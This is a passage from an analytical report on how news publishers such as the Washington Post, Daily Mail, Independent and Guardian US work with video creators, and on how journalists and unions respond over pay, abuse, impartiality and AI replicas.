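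The Post began developing Ripple more than a year before that report, so it was not a response to Jorgenson's departure. Losing any one writer would matter less under Ripple, because the Post would have many and would not have spent years promoting them. But a Substack writer has little reason to bring paying readers to the Post, and people can read the articles without subscribing. The Bulwark called Ripple "the dumbest idea in media since Quibi", a short-lived video service, and objected that the writers would have no connection to the Post or its readers.

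On 4 February 2026 the Post announced staff cuts. It first acknowledged losing a third of its newsroom, but the real figure was nearly half, according to CJR's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026). Matt Murray, the executive editor, wrote to staff that areas such as video "haven't kept up with changes in how consumers get news".

By May the video team had three people, down from about 60 two years earlier, according to *Nobody Asked for This Washington Post Podcast* in Molloy's newsletter, The Present Age, which is fiercely critical of Bezos. The drop includes people who left in 2025 as well as the February cuts. The newsletter also reports that the Post's TikTok account had stopped posting original videos and was sharing footage from news agencies. When the Post won two Pulitzer Prizes that month, it had to bring back two laid-off video operators to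 stream the announcement.

The Post did spend money on one video project, its opinion section's podcast *Make It Make Sense*, which features a rotating group of editors and columnists. The section spent $80,000 on audio and video equipment, according to a Status report cited in 404 Media's *At Least We Know the Washington Post Isn't Buying Views*. After 186 videos, the podcast's YouTube channel had 515 subscribers. The Post also put the trailer on its main channel, which had 2.85 million subscribers, but the trailer got only about 1,400 views in its first few days, or one for every 2,000 subscribers. A channel's existing subscribers won't necessarily watch new presenters. Katz (2026), in *Washington Post Opinion Editor Adam O'Neal to Step Down After One Year*, reports that O'Neal, the section's editor and one of the podcast's hosts, announced in July that he would leave at the end of August.

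Viewing figures from 2026 are weak evidence of how replaceable Jorgenson was, because by then the Post had given up most of the staff who might have replaced him.

### Jorgenson's company in late 2026

Local News International was profitable by August 2026, a year after its launch, according to CJR. It had more than 425,000 YouTube subscribers, about 60% of what Washington Post Universe had when the Post's TikTok journalist left. It also had nearly 350,000 TikTok followers, less than a fifth of the Post's following there.

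Most of its early income came from memberships, according to beehiiv, the company that supplies its newsletter software. The Publish Press reports prices of $5 a month, $15 a month or $500 a year. About 540 people paying $5 a month would bring in the same amount as 54 million Shorts views at the rate assumed above, which helps explain why Jorgenson promotes the newsletter in his videos.

Memberships alone probably don't support the company, though. If five people earned $80,000 each, it would need about 6,700 members at the lowest price just to pay them. In February 2026 its newsletter had only 13,000 free subscribers, according to Brooker. (beehiiv says "tens of thousands", but it has an interest in making the newsletter sound successful.) Gelman and Saks also sell other newsrooms advice on video, using expertise that the Post let go. The company also has a grant from MediaWise, a media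 literacy programme, to start a network of teenage creators.

In September Local News International released the first long episode of *What's Your Source?*, a series in which people phone in with questions about misinformation. Jorgenson had told Molloy in November 2025 that he hoped to have a podcast early in 2026, so longer programmes have taken more time than he expected. In late November the company was still selling memberships, with 25% off for a year.

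### Whether other journalists have done the same

Several well-known journalists have gone independent, but not always because they had a better offer. Terry Moran spent years on ABC News before the network fired him. He started on Substack in 2025 and had about 90,000 subscribers within days, according to TheWrap's *On Substack, TV News Personalities Find a 2nd — and Successful — Life*. His case shows that an audience can follow a journalist from television, but it doesn't show that publicity tempts journalists to leave.

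BuzzFeed had the same problem before TikTok, losing many of its YouTube presenters about a decade ago. Tubefilter (2025) notes that some found it hard to stay popular without the company, while others, such as Michelle Khare, did very well. People who leave and struggle get much less coverage than Jorgenson, so news stories probably make independence look safer than it is. The Publish Press cites a Pew Research Center finding that 77% of news creators have no background in or affiliation with a news organisation.

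Journalists who stay are even less visible. Emily Sweeney, a breaking news reporter at The Boston Globe, went viral with a video about a home invasion on 31 March 2026, according to CJR's *The Town* (2026). She was still at the Globe when the article came out in May, but five weeks is too short to show much. Johanna Rüdiger of Deutsche Welle is a better example, since she has run a personal TikTok account for almost six years without leaving. Jorgenson himself stayed at the Post for six years after he started its account.

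A publisher could find out how common such departures are by following everyone it trains, including those whose videos never become popular. The Wall Street Journal could compare the resignation rate of the journalists it trains over the next few years with that of untrained colleagues of similar age and seniority. It would have to account for the possibility that ambitious people are more likely both to sign up and to leave.

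## The Daily Mail, the Independent and the Guardian: bringing in people who already have an audience

Instead of retraining its reporters to compete with creators, a publisher can hire people who already know how to make the videos, go into business with someone who has a following, or pay outside writers to recommend it. Half of the executives in the Reuters Institute survey planned to partner with creators, and nearly a third planned to hire some.

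Three British publishers have tried different ways of working with creators. The Daily Mail employs young video makers to work on its own accounts. The Independent backs a football presenter's YouTube channel. The Guardian's American operation pays popular Substack writers to write for it and promote it to their readers.

### The Daily Mail puts creators on the payroll

DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, set up two social media businesses in October 2025. DMG New Media took over the Mail's TikTok and Instagram accounts and opened channels on subjects such as gaming and personal finance, while DMG Creator Media ran fashion and lifestyle brands. By August 2026 the company was calling both businesses DMG New Media.

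New Media started with 55 people and soon had 60. The two businesses together had about 100 people by March 2026, according to Digiday's *Inside The Daily Mail’s creator-led content playbook*, but only 25 to 30 of them were making original videos. The rest included designers, video editors and people who post quick news clips.

Nick Moar, who runs New Media, looks first at what applicants are doing on social media, as Tobitt reported in *Mail invests heavily in creating content for Tiktok and Instagram* (2025). He said most of his team were 28 or younger and less likely than the rest of the newsroom to have gone to university. He found one video editor through compilations the editor had made for the Argentine footballer Paulo Dybala. Some, but not all, of the presenters have journalism degrees, and Moar calls them "a different type of journalist for the social era".

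Few of them seem to have brought a large audience. Prashan Leigh, who interviews people in the street, had nearly 20,000 followers of his own on TikTok, where the Mail's news account has more than 26 million. Mimi Yates came through an internship and a screen test, and now reports on subjects such as illegal fight clubs and people who have jobs but no home. The Mail is hiring mainly for skill. It offers a salary, a production team and far more viewers than a beginner could reach alone, and it keeps the followers because the videos go out on its own accounts.

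The Mail also keeps editorial control. Leigh and Yates pitch ideas to its editors at a daily meeting. Moar's team tries a new format seven to ten times, adjusting it along the way, and expects it to get about as many views as the channel's average video. An idea can become a finished video in six hours, Moar told The Media Leader.

Most of the Mail's videos still have no creator in them. At launch the team posted about 100 videos a day, including seven or eight original ones with a presenter. By March, creators were making 10 to 20 a day.

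DMG says these videos do better than its others, averaging 250,000 to 300,000 views. But videos on the Mail's main account average about 250,000 and those on Mail Sport 200,000, so the gain is at most 20% over the main account and 50% over Mail Sport. Original videos almost certainly take more work than quick clips, and the extra views alone probably wouldn't justify that work.

There is also reason for caution about the company's claim of six to seven billion views a month, since 100 videos a day with 250,000 views each would produce only 750 million a month. Older videos, other platforms and a few enormous hits may account for much of the rest.

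### What advertisers pay the Mail for

The stronger argument for creators is that advertisers want to appear in their videos. Brand partnerships provide most of New Media's funding, according to Press Gazette's *DMG Media expands social media publishing team with senior hires*. Many involve branded content, meaning articles or videos that an advertiser pays for and that resemble the publisher's own work. The deals vary a good deal:

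- Nationwide, a British building society, was the launch partner for the social channel of This is Money, the Mail's personal finance brand. The channel gained 200,000 followers in four or five months.
- Supercell, a games company, paid for two videos on the gaming channel. A TikTok it sponsored there had more than 11 million views.
- Primark, a clothing chain, paid for a video in which Yates announced a "major find" in the style of a breaking news report.
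- McDonald's paid for a video in which a journalist investigated whether its burgers are made of beef.

DMG also runs social media channels for other companies, according to DMG Media's *Daily Mail launches new social media publishers*.

By the time Hannah Blake, the commercial managing director, spoke to Brooker (2026) for *Social media content creation mastery*, the company had 25 full-time creators and seven people selling advertising directly. Deals for a series could reach six figures, while the platforms paid little. Blake advised publishers to post often, learn from the results and not spend too long perfecting a video that may fail anyway. She also told them not to copy material from their websites or printed editions. *You*, the Mail on Sunday's magazine, has moved away from posting pictures of its front covers.

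She also said news is harder to make money from and less likely to engage viewers, which matters for any newspaper that hopes creators will fund its reporting. The Mail's approach could do well as a business and still produce mostly shopping, sport and celebrity videos.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade body, put US advertising spending on creators at $37 billion for 2025, about a quarter more than the year before, Digiday reported. Goldman Sachs has estimated the worldwide "creator economy", a much broader category, at $250 billion. But publishers have to compete for this advertising money with creators who have devoted followings. Abigail Niziankiewicz, who buys advertising for brands at the agency Mediassociates, called the Mail's plan smart but "fundamentally different" from working with an independent creator, and wanted evidence that its presenters get the same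 engagement.

If 100 people cost £45,000 each, the company needs £4.5 million a year to pay them, or 30 deals worth £150,000 each. That seems within reach for a publisher with 150 million followers, though probably not for a regional newspaper.

The McDonald's video is the hardest of these deals to defend. It is labelled as paid for by McDonald's, but the company would hardly have paid for an investigation that might embarrass it. Moar considers the video a success and says that journalistic credibility is crucial even in paid work. Blake argues that viewers buy what creators recommend because they trust them, so a publisher that wastes this trust loses what sponsors pay for. She gives the example of Eliza, DMG's fashion brand. In its most popular series, people in the street guess which of two outfits is more expensive. If a sponsor's clothes wouldn't pass for luxury, Eliza offers to make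 a different kind of video, such as an interview with the sponsor's founder. This protects the game, but it also means viewers are unlikely to see a sponsor's product do badly.

### Living on other companies' platforms

Eliza closed its website in 2025 and now publishes only on social media, where it was getting around 50 million views a month. When the host of a panel reported by Press Gazette asked whether this left Eliza dependent on algorithms, Blake said she heard that worry only from people in traditional businesses.

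She has a point, since many creators earn a living without a website. But a creator who loses half their views can cut back for a few months, while DMG has about 100 salaries to pay. Selling branded content directly gives the company some protection. Gabriel Dorosz, who leads advertising work at the International News Media Association, told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that selling a branded video across several platforms is more durable than selling advertising space on one of them. Those sales still depend on people seeing the video.

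Other publishers are less enthusiastic about relying on social media. The business magazine Fortune has nearly a million Instagram followers. But in the Reuters Institute's *We need to rethink what news is*, its representative on a panel said that social media was "very difficult to monetise" and that the real value lay in Fortune's site, events, newsletters and subscriptions.

The Mail may also find it hard to keep its best presenters once viewers know them, as the Washington Post did with Dave Jorgenson. It may already be preparing for this. DMG New Media has advertised for a head of talent to set up an agency that would manage its existing creators and build a network of outside ones. Such agencies usually take a commission on their clients' deals, so the Mail could earn money from creators whose channels it doesn't own, possibly including former employees.

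CNN took a similar approach in 2025 with CNN Creators, a team of young presenters in Doha who make videos for social media and for its international television channel. In March 2026, Digiday counted CNN among the companies building creator networks. The Belgian newspaper group Mediahuis also uses creators to reach young people, through SPIL. SPIL doesn't carry the name of any Mediahuis newspaper, which may help it reach people who would never open one, but it also has to build a following from nothing.

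### The Independent goes into business with Adam Clery

Adam Clery explains football tactics on YouTube and used to present videos for the magazine FourFourTwo. In spring 2025 the Independent, a British newspaper that is now online-only, signed him as creative director of a new unit, Independent Studio. His channel, The Adam Clery Football Channel (ACFC), had started the week before and already had more than 30,000 subscribers, according to Digiday's *The Independent bets big on individual talent-led verticals*. New channels rarely grow that fast unless the presenter brings viewers from elsewhere.

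Clery gets a production team, promotion on the Independent's site, and salespeople who find sponsors and handle contracts. Al Brown, the studio's head of content, thinks this appeals to creators because working alone is exhausting. In return, the Independent gets a football show that already has an audience, and it can sell the show alongside the work of its own football writers.

The Independent had no fixed formula for sharing revenue at the launch. In The Media Leader's *Journalism and creator economy ‘converge’ at The Independent*, Brown said that the studio sets pay case by case and that Clery needed a separate agreement because he brought a large, loyal audience. The studio wants "elements of shared ownership" in some shows, depending on how much work each side does. Brown didn't give Clery's share or say who would keep the channel if Clery and the Independent parted.

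By the summer of 2025, ACFC had 138,000 subscribers, and people watched its videos for an average of seven minutes and 25 seconds. Brown said no other Independent channel had grown so quickly. The sports streaming company Dazn sponsored Clery's coverage of the Club World Cup, and the show was already profitable.

Sponsorship probably made the show profitable. If each subscriber watched one video a week, ACFC would have about 600,000 views a month. At the $5.50 per 1,000 views assumed earlier for ordinary YouTube videos, it would earn about $3,300 a month, which might pay for one junior employee. A sponsor pays for the connection with Clery and his subject as well as for the views, so a channel of this size can charge sponsors much more than YouTube pays. But the show's profit doesn't mean the whole studio, which then had 18 staff, was making money.

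Football also makes this easier than most subjects do, because it has obvious sponsors and a new match to discuss every few days. Brown admitted that current affairs and documentaries can be hard to sell because brands worry about appearing beside them, much as Blake found at the Mail.

At least in its first months, the studio found it easier to promote journalists than to sign another creator like Clery. It made podcasts with two journalists, Emilie Lavinia on wellness and Lucie McInerney on culture. It was also planning a personal finance series and had a creator in mind to present it. The arrangement with Clery has lasted. *Adam Clery*, a profile compiled from public sources, lists videos that the Independent published in August 2026, including one on Arsenal's Community Shield win over Manchester City.

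Signing a star can cause trouble with existing staff. Miguel Delaney, the Independent's chief football writer, has made podcasts with Clery. If a newspaper pays a presenter partly through a share of the show, the reporters who appear with him may reasonably ask for one too. Brown compares the job to running a football club, where players also earn very different amounts, and says both creators and journalists should feel they have a stake in the shows. He asked The Media Leader, "When do people become creators or talent?" and hasn't settled on an answer.

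### The Guardian pays writers for their recommendation

The Guardian's American operation, Guardian US, wants writers rather than video presenters, and the writers it recruits don't become employees. Louise Bokkenheuser, its first senior editor for talent partnerships, looks for opinion writers with large followings whose values match what she calls the Guardian's "progressive ethos". They write for the Guardian and recommend it to their own readers, and the Guardian promotes them in return. Bokkenheuser told Scire (2026), in *Meet the first-ever senior editor of talent partnerships at The Guardian U.S*, that the Guardian pays them both to write and to promote it.

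Two of the writers are Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, and Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist who has covered the Epstein files. Phang is new to the Guardian. Reich already wrote for it, so the new part of his deal is the formal agreement that he and the paper will promote each other.

Bokkenheuser's reason for doing this is that "search has basically disappeared as a form of discovery for our readers", which she called a possible "existential problem" for publishers. Publishers still get some of their pageviews from search, so her claim is an exaggeration for the industry as a whole if taken literally. But she was talking about discovery, and search may bring in very few new readers if many of the remaining visits come from people who already know the paper, such as those who type "Guardian" into Google.

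Guardian US gained more than 22,000 subscribers on Substack in its first month there. They are worth more to it than the same number of TikTok followers, because Substack gives publishers their subscribers' email addresses and lets them take the list elsewhere. The Guardian could therefore keep emailing them if it fell out with Substack or Reich. Guardian US had told Columbia Journalism Review that it was expanding its newsletters to avoid depending on a third-party platform.

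The 22,000 aren't necessarily new readers, though, because many people who subscribe to a newspaper's Substack in its first weeks probably know the newspaper already. According to Press Gazette, the Guardian had the same question when it put its food newsletter, Feast, on Substack as an experiment. It could find out how many subscribers were new by checking their addresses against its existing mailing lists and asking those who weren't on the lists whether they had read the Guardian before.

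Bokkenheuser's job began as a one-year trial. The Guardian advertised the post as "Senior Editor, Talent Partnerships", with a salary of $122,000 to $129,000. The advert asked for roughly six writers and set goals for email sign-ups, app downloads and income from readers. The Guardian has no paywall, and about half of its revenue comes from readers, many of whom give voluntarily. It has 500,000 paying digital supporters in the United States and Canada.

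The writers' fees aren't public, but if each of the six gets $30,000 a year, the trial would cost about $305,000, including the editor's salary. If new supporters give $100 a year each, the Guardian would need about 3,050 of them to cover that, or one in seven of the people who signed up in the first month. Few mailing lists get that large a share of their subscribers to give money. If 3% did, the Guardian would need a list of about 100,000, which it could reach within a year or two if the early growth continues. It also gets articles it might otherwise have paid someone else to write.

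There are reasons to doubt it will last. Scire pointed out that The Atlantic had tried something similar a few years earlier and it didn't work out. Most readers of writers who share the Guardian's politics may also know the Guardian already, and the supply of popular progressive writers is limited. A smaller problem is that readers can only judge the paid recommendations fairly if the writers make clear that the Guardian is paying.

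### Control, cost and what remains afterwards

The three arrangements differ most in what the publisher owns.

| | Daily Mail | Independent | Guardian US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it brings in | Young video makers, mostly little known | A presenter with a large following | Well-known opinion writers |
| Editorial control | High, because they are staff who pitch to its editors | Shared with the presenter | Over pieces written for the Guardian, but not over the writers' newsletters |
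| Main costs | About 100 salaries | A studio, and a negotiated deal with the presenter | One editor and the writers' fees |
| What remains when someone leaves | Accounts, followers and formats | Whatever the contract gives it | Articles, and the email addresses of people who signed up |

The Mail would lose the least if any one presenter left, but it has to build most of its presenters' popularity itself and pay for everything in the meantime. The Independent got an audience immediately, but it probably depends the most on one person. If Clery left, the Independent could hardly carry on with The Adam Clery Football Channel, even if it owned the channel.

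The Guardian's arrangement is the cheapest and the easiest to end. It also avoids the Washington Post's problem, because Reich and Phang had their own followings before the deal and nobody expects them to hand those over. A small publisher could do the same, for example by paying a popular local newsletter writer for a monthly column and a regular recommendation.

### Whether the newsroom changes

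A newspaper can do all of this without changing how its own reporters work. If the creators then leave, the newsroom is no better at making videos than before. The Washington Post had a similar problem when it kept its social media unit outside the main newsroom.

Brown says creators can "show the art of the possible" by helping to plan the Independent's video and audio coverage of a subject. Delaney's podcasts with Clery are an example, though Delaney already wrote a football newsletter and had his own podcast, so he may not have needed much persuading. At the Mail, creators attend meetings with editors, and many of their videos end up on the website. The Guardian's advert asks the new editor to develop ideas for its existing columnists too. These are sensible ways to spread creators' knowledge, but they aren't evidence that reporters have changed how they work. The publishers could check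 by counting how many staff reporters make their own videos or newsletters a year after working with a creator.

It may not matter much if journalists don't change. Graham Page, head of media at the consultancy Q5, said in *What publishers can learn from creators* (Tobitt, 2026) that publishers are asking journalists to show more personality, give more opinions and publish faster. Many good reporters would do this badly, and some shouldn't do it at all. Paying Reich for his opinions lets the Guardian have a popular personality without asking a political correspondent to take sides.

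A publisher can also use both hired creators and its own presenters. The Guardian's own presenters include Matilda Boseley in Australia, who makes short videos for social media, and in 2026 the paper launched its first American video podcast. If a newspaper relies only on hired creators, they will probably help its sport and lifestyle sections most, because that is where the sponsors are. Reporters who cover courts or local government would still need training, or another way to reach people who no longer find them through Google.

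## How journalists, editors and unions have responded

The journalists who most support the plan tend to be those who were already making videos under their own names. Others doubt that reporters can do it well, or worry about the extra hours, the abuse and the pressure to have opinions. Unions have so far put most of their public effort into pay and AI.

### The case for making more journalists visible

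Sophia Smith Galer, a British journalist who became known on TikTok while working for the BBC, thinks newsrooms have moved too slowly. Viralect, the social media consultancy she founded, counted the followers of 526 UK journalists on six platforms between August and October 2025. Net Influencer reports that 64% of them had no "meaningful" following on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube.

Smith Galer calls this a "visibility crisis". She argues that people increasingly get news from individuals, and that a small group of journalists, many of them men or television personalities, gets most of the attention. If newsrooms promote only their well-known journalists, she expects most journalists' work to go unseen and misinformation to take its place.

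Net Influencer doesn't say how many followers Viralect counted as meaningful, but it gives thresholds for two other findings. Nearly half of the journalists had no more than 5,000 followers on any platform, and 0.6%, or about three people, had at least 20,000 on each of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

Journalists' position on video is probably worse than the 64% figure suggests, because only 13.5% had a meaningful following on TikTok or YouTube. If Viralect used the same threshold for both findings, more than a fifth of the journalists reached it only on Instagram, where many people post photographs. Most of the journalists (93%) had a public account on X, the platform that executives in the Reuters Institute survey were most eager to leave.

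Viralect chose journalists with public roles who were easy to find online, so the average British journalist is probably even less visible. Follower counts can't show whether the less visible journalists in the sample tried video and failed or never tried it. They also can't show whether followers trust a journalist or read their work. Viralect recommends that newsrooms invest in vertical video and help journalists develop an identity on camera. It is a social media consultancy, so it might hope to be hired for that work.

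Most journalists would not become popular even if their newsrooms took this advice. A few people get most of the attention on these platforms, among creators as well as journalists, and training everyone wouldn't change that. A better goal for most reporters might be a small audience that cares about their subject. A court reporter with 3,000 local followers may be doing what a regional newspaper needs, though that number would look poor in a study like Viralect's.

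### Whether good reporters are good on camera

Kyle Chayka, who writes about internet culture for The New Yorker, doubts that journalism and creator work suit the same people. In his November essay *The writers trying to make news on YouTube*, quoted in Culpepper (2026), which has the same title, he writes that an experienced journalist's cynicism doesn't necessarily fit "the job of emoting winningly on camera".

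A good investigative reporter is suspicious and willing to annoy people, while a successful creator usually has to be likeable. Training can teach a reporter how to hold a microphone, but it probably can't do much for someone who hates performing. Some reporters also have practical reasons to stay unknown, such as attending meetings where they would rather not be recognised.

Some journalists are excellent at both reporting and creator-style video, but they are rare and have other options. Joanna Stern made funny, inventive videos for years as The Wall Street Journal's personal technology columnist, and one of her documentaries won an Emmy. She has since left the paper, Semafor reported.

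Reporters also don't have to be charming in every kind of video. Someone who found an important document can hold viewers' interest by showing it and explaining what it means. The video teams at the Journal and The New York Times similarly found that strong images and exclusive reporting keep people watching even if they have never heard of the reporter.

### What changed at local television stations

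American local television stations are rebuilding their newsroom routines around stories made specifically for TikTok and other platforms, Katz (2026) reports in *Verified, Vertical*. They are doing so even though their reporters already know how to talk to a camera.

Mike Beaudet welcomes the push for journalists to work more like creators. He is an investigative reporter at WCVB in Boston and runs a Northeastern University project on reinventing local television news. About 165,000 people watched the 6 p.m. newscast that carried his two-part investigation into police officers who resigned before they could face discipline, while a version made for TikTok got about 444,000 views. "Those are the numbers I want to bang over people's heads," he told Katz.

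The two numbers measure different things, because TikTok counts a view almost as soon as a video starts and one person can produce several. If only a fifth of the views lasted long enough for someone to follow the story, that would be about 89,000 views, or roughly half the newscast's audience. Many of those viewers may also live far from Boston, which would make them of little use to the local businesses that advertise on WCVB.

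Beaudet's argument still holds, though. He is worried about people who would never watch the 6 p.m. news, and even 89,000 of them would add substantially to the audience for an investigation the station had already paid for.

The main change in routine is that a reporter or producer has to plan for TikTok before filming. A proper TikTok version needs some vertical shots and a second script that opens with the most striking fact. Cutting a clip from a finished newscast report takes little effort, but the result looks like television.

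This adds work, because the station still has to fill the 6 p.m. newscast. Newspapers have more freedom to replace one task with another. Executives in the Reuters Institute survey already planned to cut back on general news and service journalism. A reporter who stopped writing two routine two-hour articles a week would have four hours for a video. But The New York Times asks for a video in addition to the article. Newspaper reporters also usually start without a camera operator or footage.

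### Hours and pay

Unions seem to have published very little about video duties, extra pay for them or a right to refuse them. The International Federation of Journalists' response to the survey finding that 76% of executives want staff to work more like creators was a blog post by an intern, *Reuters digital report 2026*. It mainly summarises the survey and takes no position on workload or pay.

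The NewsGuild, the main union for newspaper journalists in the United States, has published summaries of several recent contracts. The summaries cover AI, wages and job security, but none mentions video duties. The full contracts are much longer and may cover them. General rules on working hours can also apply to video work without mentioning it.

Journalists at the magazine TIME ratified a contract on 11 May 2026 under which hourly workers start to earn overtime after 35 hours a week instead of 40, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract* (2026). The lowest salary in the contract is $70,000, or about $38 an hour for a 35-hour week. At that rate, three hours of filming and editing on top of a 35-hour week would earn an hourly worker about $173 if TIME pays time and a half for overtime, compared with about $115 under the old threshold.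 Salaried reporters generally don't get overtime, so they wouldn't benefit from a rule like this.

Most reporters would do better with a fixed payment or fewer articles to write than with a share of what the videos earn, because platforms pay so little for short videos.

Stars with large followings can negotiate alone, while a reporter with 2,000 followers probably needs the union. Korach (2026) reports in *The Times' Talent Trap* that video and podcast presenters are leaving The New York Times for better-paid work, and that the paper's leadership tried to bring back one of the best known.

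The union at The New York Times was having trouble getting a deal. More than 100 employees rallied outside the paper's headquarters in late May, almost three months after their contract expired (Labrie, 2026, *After Nearly Three Months Since Their Last Contract Expired*). Marc Lacey, a managing editor at the paper, has said that its journalists are among the best paid in the industry.

Unions also care about who gets the video work. In NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*, Isaac Aronow, a games editor on the union's bargaining committee, says keeping union work within the union is a priority. He credits existing limits on subcontracting with saving jobs on the sports desk when the company handed sports coverage to The Athletic. At the Los Angeles Times, the union blocked an attempt to give more newsroom work to people outside the union.

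Clauses like these could make it harder for a publisher to hire outside creators, as the Daily Mail and the Guardian have done. They also put unions in an awkward position, because protecting reporters from extra video work gives the publisher a reason to bring in someone else, while claiming that work for union members means some of them will have to do it.

### Refusing to take part

The Wall Street Journal says it doesn't push reporters into video. That policy protects reporters less if editors later promote the people with the biggest followings. In recent American disputes, the closest thing to a formal right of refusal concerns bylines on articles that AI has rewritten.

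McClatchy, an American newspaper group, uses an AI tool to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that the group's newspapers credit these versions differently. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, uses the reporter's name with a note about AI. At the Sacramento Bee, where journalists ratified a contract with AI provisions in February, reporters withhold their names and the paper credits an editor instead. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter there, objects to having her interviews with bereaved families turned into a list of takeaways.

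Other unions have won similar rights. WGA East (2026) announced in April that its members at CBS News 24/7 could decline a credit or byline when the company uses generative AI.

The McClatchy dispute also shows why a right to refuse may not be enough. Idaho Statesman reporters told CJR through their union that they feared falling behind in page views, which their managers track, if they kept their names off AI-written versions. Reporters who decline to make videos could have the same problem with follower counts. A useful clause would therefore have to stop managers from penalizing refusals in performance reviews.

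Refusing to appear in a video differs from withholding a byline, because the newspaper can still publish an article without the byline but has to find another presenter or do without the video.

### Who controls a journalist's face and voice

A publisher that films its reporters every week soon has enough material to make AI copies of them. Aronow doesn't want management to create an AI version of him that gives sudoku tips, and his union asked for its contract to ban such copies.

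The Times has largely accepted this point. Lacey told the NewsGuild that management had agreed not to make digital replicas of workers without their permission. The Times has resisted many of the union's other AI proposals, including a share of the money it earns by licensing articles to AI companies. Lacey's general objection is that the technology changes too quickly for contract restrictions to make sense.

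Managers at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, made the same argument. Tyson Evans, its chief product and brand officer, told CJR that ProPublica had promised the union not to use AI to create replicas of employees' work, but that guarantees did not belong in a contract lasting several years. ProPublica's journalists later won a contract after a one-day strike. Its main AI terms, according to NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition*, create a committee and require ProPublica to keep an AI policy that provides for transparency and human involvement.

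The argument about changing technology is reasonable for uses of AI such as research, where nobody knows which tools will exist in three years. It is much weaker for reporters' faces and voices, because reporters will have the same interest in deciding whether a company may imitate them however good the imitation gets.

It is harder to define what counts as permission. A new reporter might sign a general consent form, make 300 videos and leave for a competitor three years later. The publisher could then argue that the form still lets it make new videos with the reporter's face. A stronger clause would require consent for each use, with that consent expiring when the reporter leaves, and could also set a fee.

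Such clauses are difficult to negotiate partly because an AI copy may not lead to any job losses. In the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, a union representative says the difficult issue is which uses of AI to allow when they don't change the size of the workforce. In November 2026, Reuters journalists authorised a strike over wages and AI protections.

### When the most popular clips sound like opinions

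Granger (2026) observes in *What happens when journalism, activism and content creation collide* that journalists who want to seem impartial are at a disadvantage on platforms that reward strong opinions. He reports on a conference session with Valeriia Voshchevska, a Ukrainian who worked for Newsweek and Amnesty International before she began making videos about Russia's invasion. She says the war forced her into it because she saw a gap nobody else was filling. She makes it clear to viewers which side she is on, which a political reporter at a national broadcaster usually can't do.

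The BBC has some of the strictest social media rules. Guidance introduced in October 2020 tells news staff not to give personal opinions on politics, public policy or other controversial subjects, even on their own accounts. Stating in their profile that their views are their own doesn't exempt them. But the BBC's editorial guidelines allow journalists to make professional judgements if they have the evidence. In 2023, after a dispute over the football presenter Gary Lineker's posts about asylum policy, the BBC wrote separate, looser rules for presenters of major programmes outside news.

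Suppose a political reporter posts 20 clips in a month about a new tax. In 16 of them she explains who will pay it, and these get 10,000 views each. The other four sound like opinions and get 100,000 views each. Those four bring in 71% of her 560,000 views, so many people will know her only as a commentator.

This is roughly how the BBC's distinction would apply to the four popular clips:

| What the reporter does | Would it be acceptable? |
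|---|---|
| Shows that the official forecast is half of what the minister promised | Yes, because it is a judgement that viewers can check |
| Says the minister "got this wrong" | Only if the clip gives the evidence and the mistake is one of fact |
| Calls the tax unfair | No, because people disagree about fairness for political reasons |
| Plays the minister's speech and rolls her eyes | Probably not, although she hasn't said anything |

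An eye-roll can make a creator feel like a friend, and an editor who reads only the script would miss it. The editor also has to review the journalist's four clips together. Even if each is accurate, viewers can reasonably conclude that she is against a party if all four criticise it. She should test the opposition's claims just as hard.

The newspaper may also be encouraging the problem. If the reporter has a follower target, she has good reason to make more clips like the popular four. A political editor could drop that target and judge her clips on accuracy. The reporter could also open with the forecast, which is surprising enough to attract viewers without her adding an opinion. Even with half the views of the opinionated clips, that clip would get five times as many as her ordinary explanations.

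Editorial oversight is harder on personal channels, since an editor may never see a clip before it goes out. The BBC deals with this by applying its rules to personal accounts too. Ivaylo Stanchev, at the Bulgarian business publication Capital, has been drafting guidelines for staff who also work as creators. A newsroom that encourages personal channels needs to decide early whether an editor can ask a reporter to delete a post.

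### Abuse of journalists who become visible

Reporters who show their faces and invite comments give hostile viewers an easy way to reach them. In late 2020, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists surveyed journalists in 125 countries about online violence. Of the 714 women who answered, 73% had experienced it, and a quarter had received threats of physical violence. One in five reported offline attacks or abuse that they linked to online violence.

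A survey that UN Women published in December 2025 put the last figure at 42% for women in journalism and the media. The risk hasn't necessarily doubled, because the two surveys had different samples and people who have suffered abuse may be more likely to answer. The surveys also don't compare women who appear in videos with women who only write. But they describe a problem that was already serious before publishers began asking more reporters to build a public profile.

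Many of the women in the 2020 survey protected themselves in ways a creator can't easily copy. About 30% censored themselves on social media, 20% withdrew from all online interaction and 18% avoided engaging with their audience. Reporters who use the Detroit Free Press method, however, end each video by asking viewers to comment, because comments help the video spread. A reporter who turns comments off will be safer but will probably reach fewer people.

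This may partly explain why the men in Viralect's study had, on average, about three times as many followers as the women. There are other possible explanations, such as a few very famous male presenters raising the men's average. Women seemed to have an advantage only on Instagram. Still, a publisher that rewards follower growth without dealing with abuse would probably reward men more often.

Los Angeles Times journalists won some protection from online harassment in December 2025, when they voted 156 to 23 for a contract that affirms the paper's duty to act when staff experience it, according to LAT Guild's *After 3 years of negotiations, L.A. Times journalists ratify new contract* (2025). The union's announcement doesn't specify what action the paper must take. In the 2020 survey, only a quarter of the women had reported abuse to their employer, and some of those got no response or were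 told to toughen up.

A colleague could read the comments first and pass on only the real questions, sparing the reporter the worst of the abuse. That is practical on the publisher's own accounts, but on a personal account the reporter would have to share the password or deal with the abuse alone, often in the evening. A publisher that trains reporters to build personal accounts should accept the same duty to protect them there as on its own accounts.

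### Whether unions should let creators in

Some unions are deciding whether independent news creators can join. The European Federation of Journalists surveyed 26 of its member organisations in November 2025. Nine had no clear policy yet, eight did not accept news creators, and eight accepted those who met certain conditions, according to a blog post for CMPF, a Florence-based research centre on media freedom.

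Most of the refusals are due to existing rules rather than hostility. In countries such as Belgium and Finland, members may have to hold a national press card, earn most of their income from journalism or avoid commercial work. A strict ban on commercial work could also cause trouble for staff journalists whose employers ask them to present branded content.

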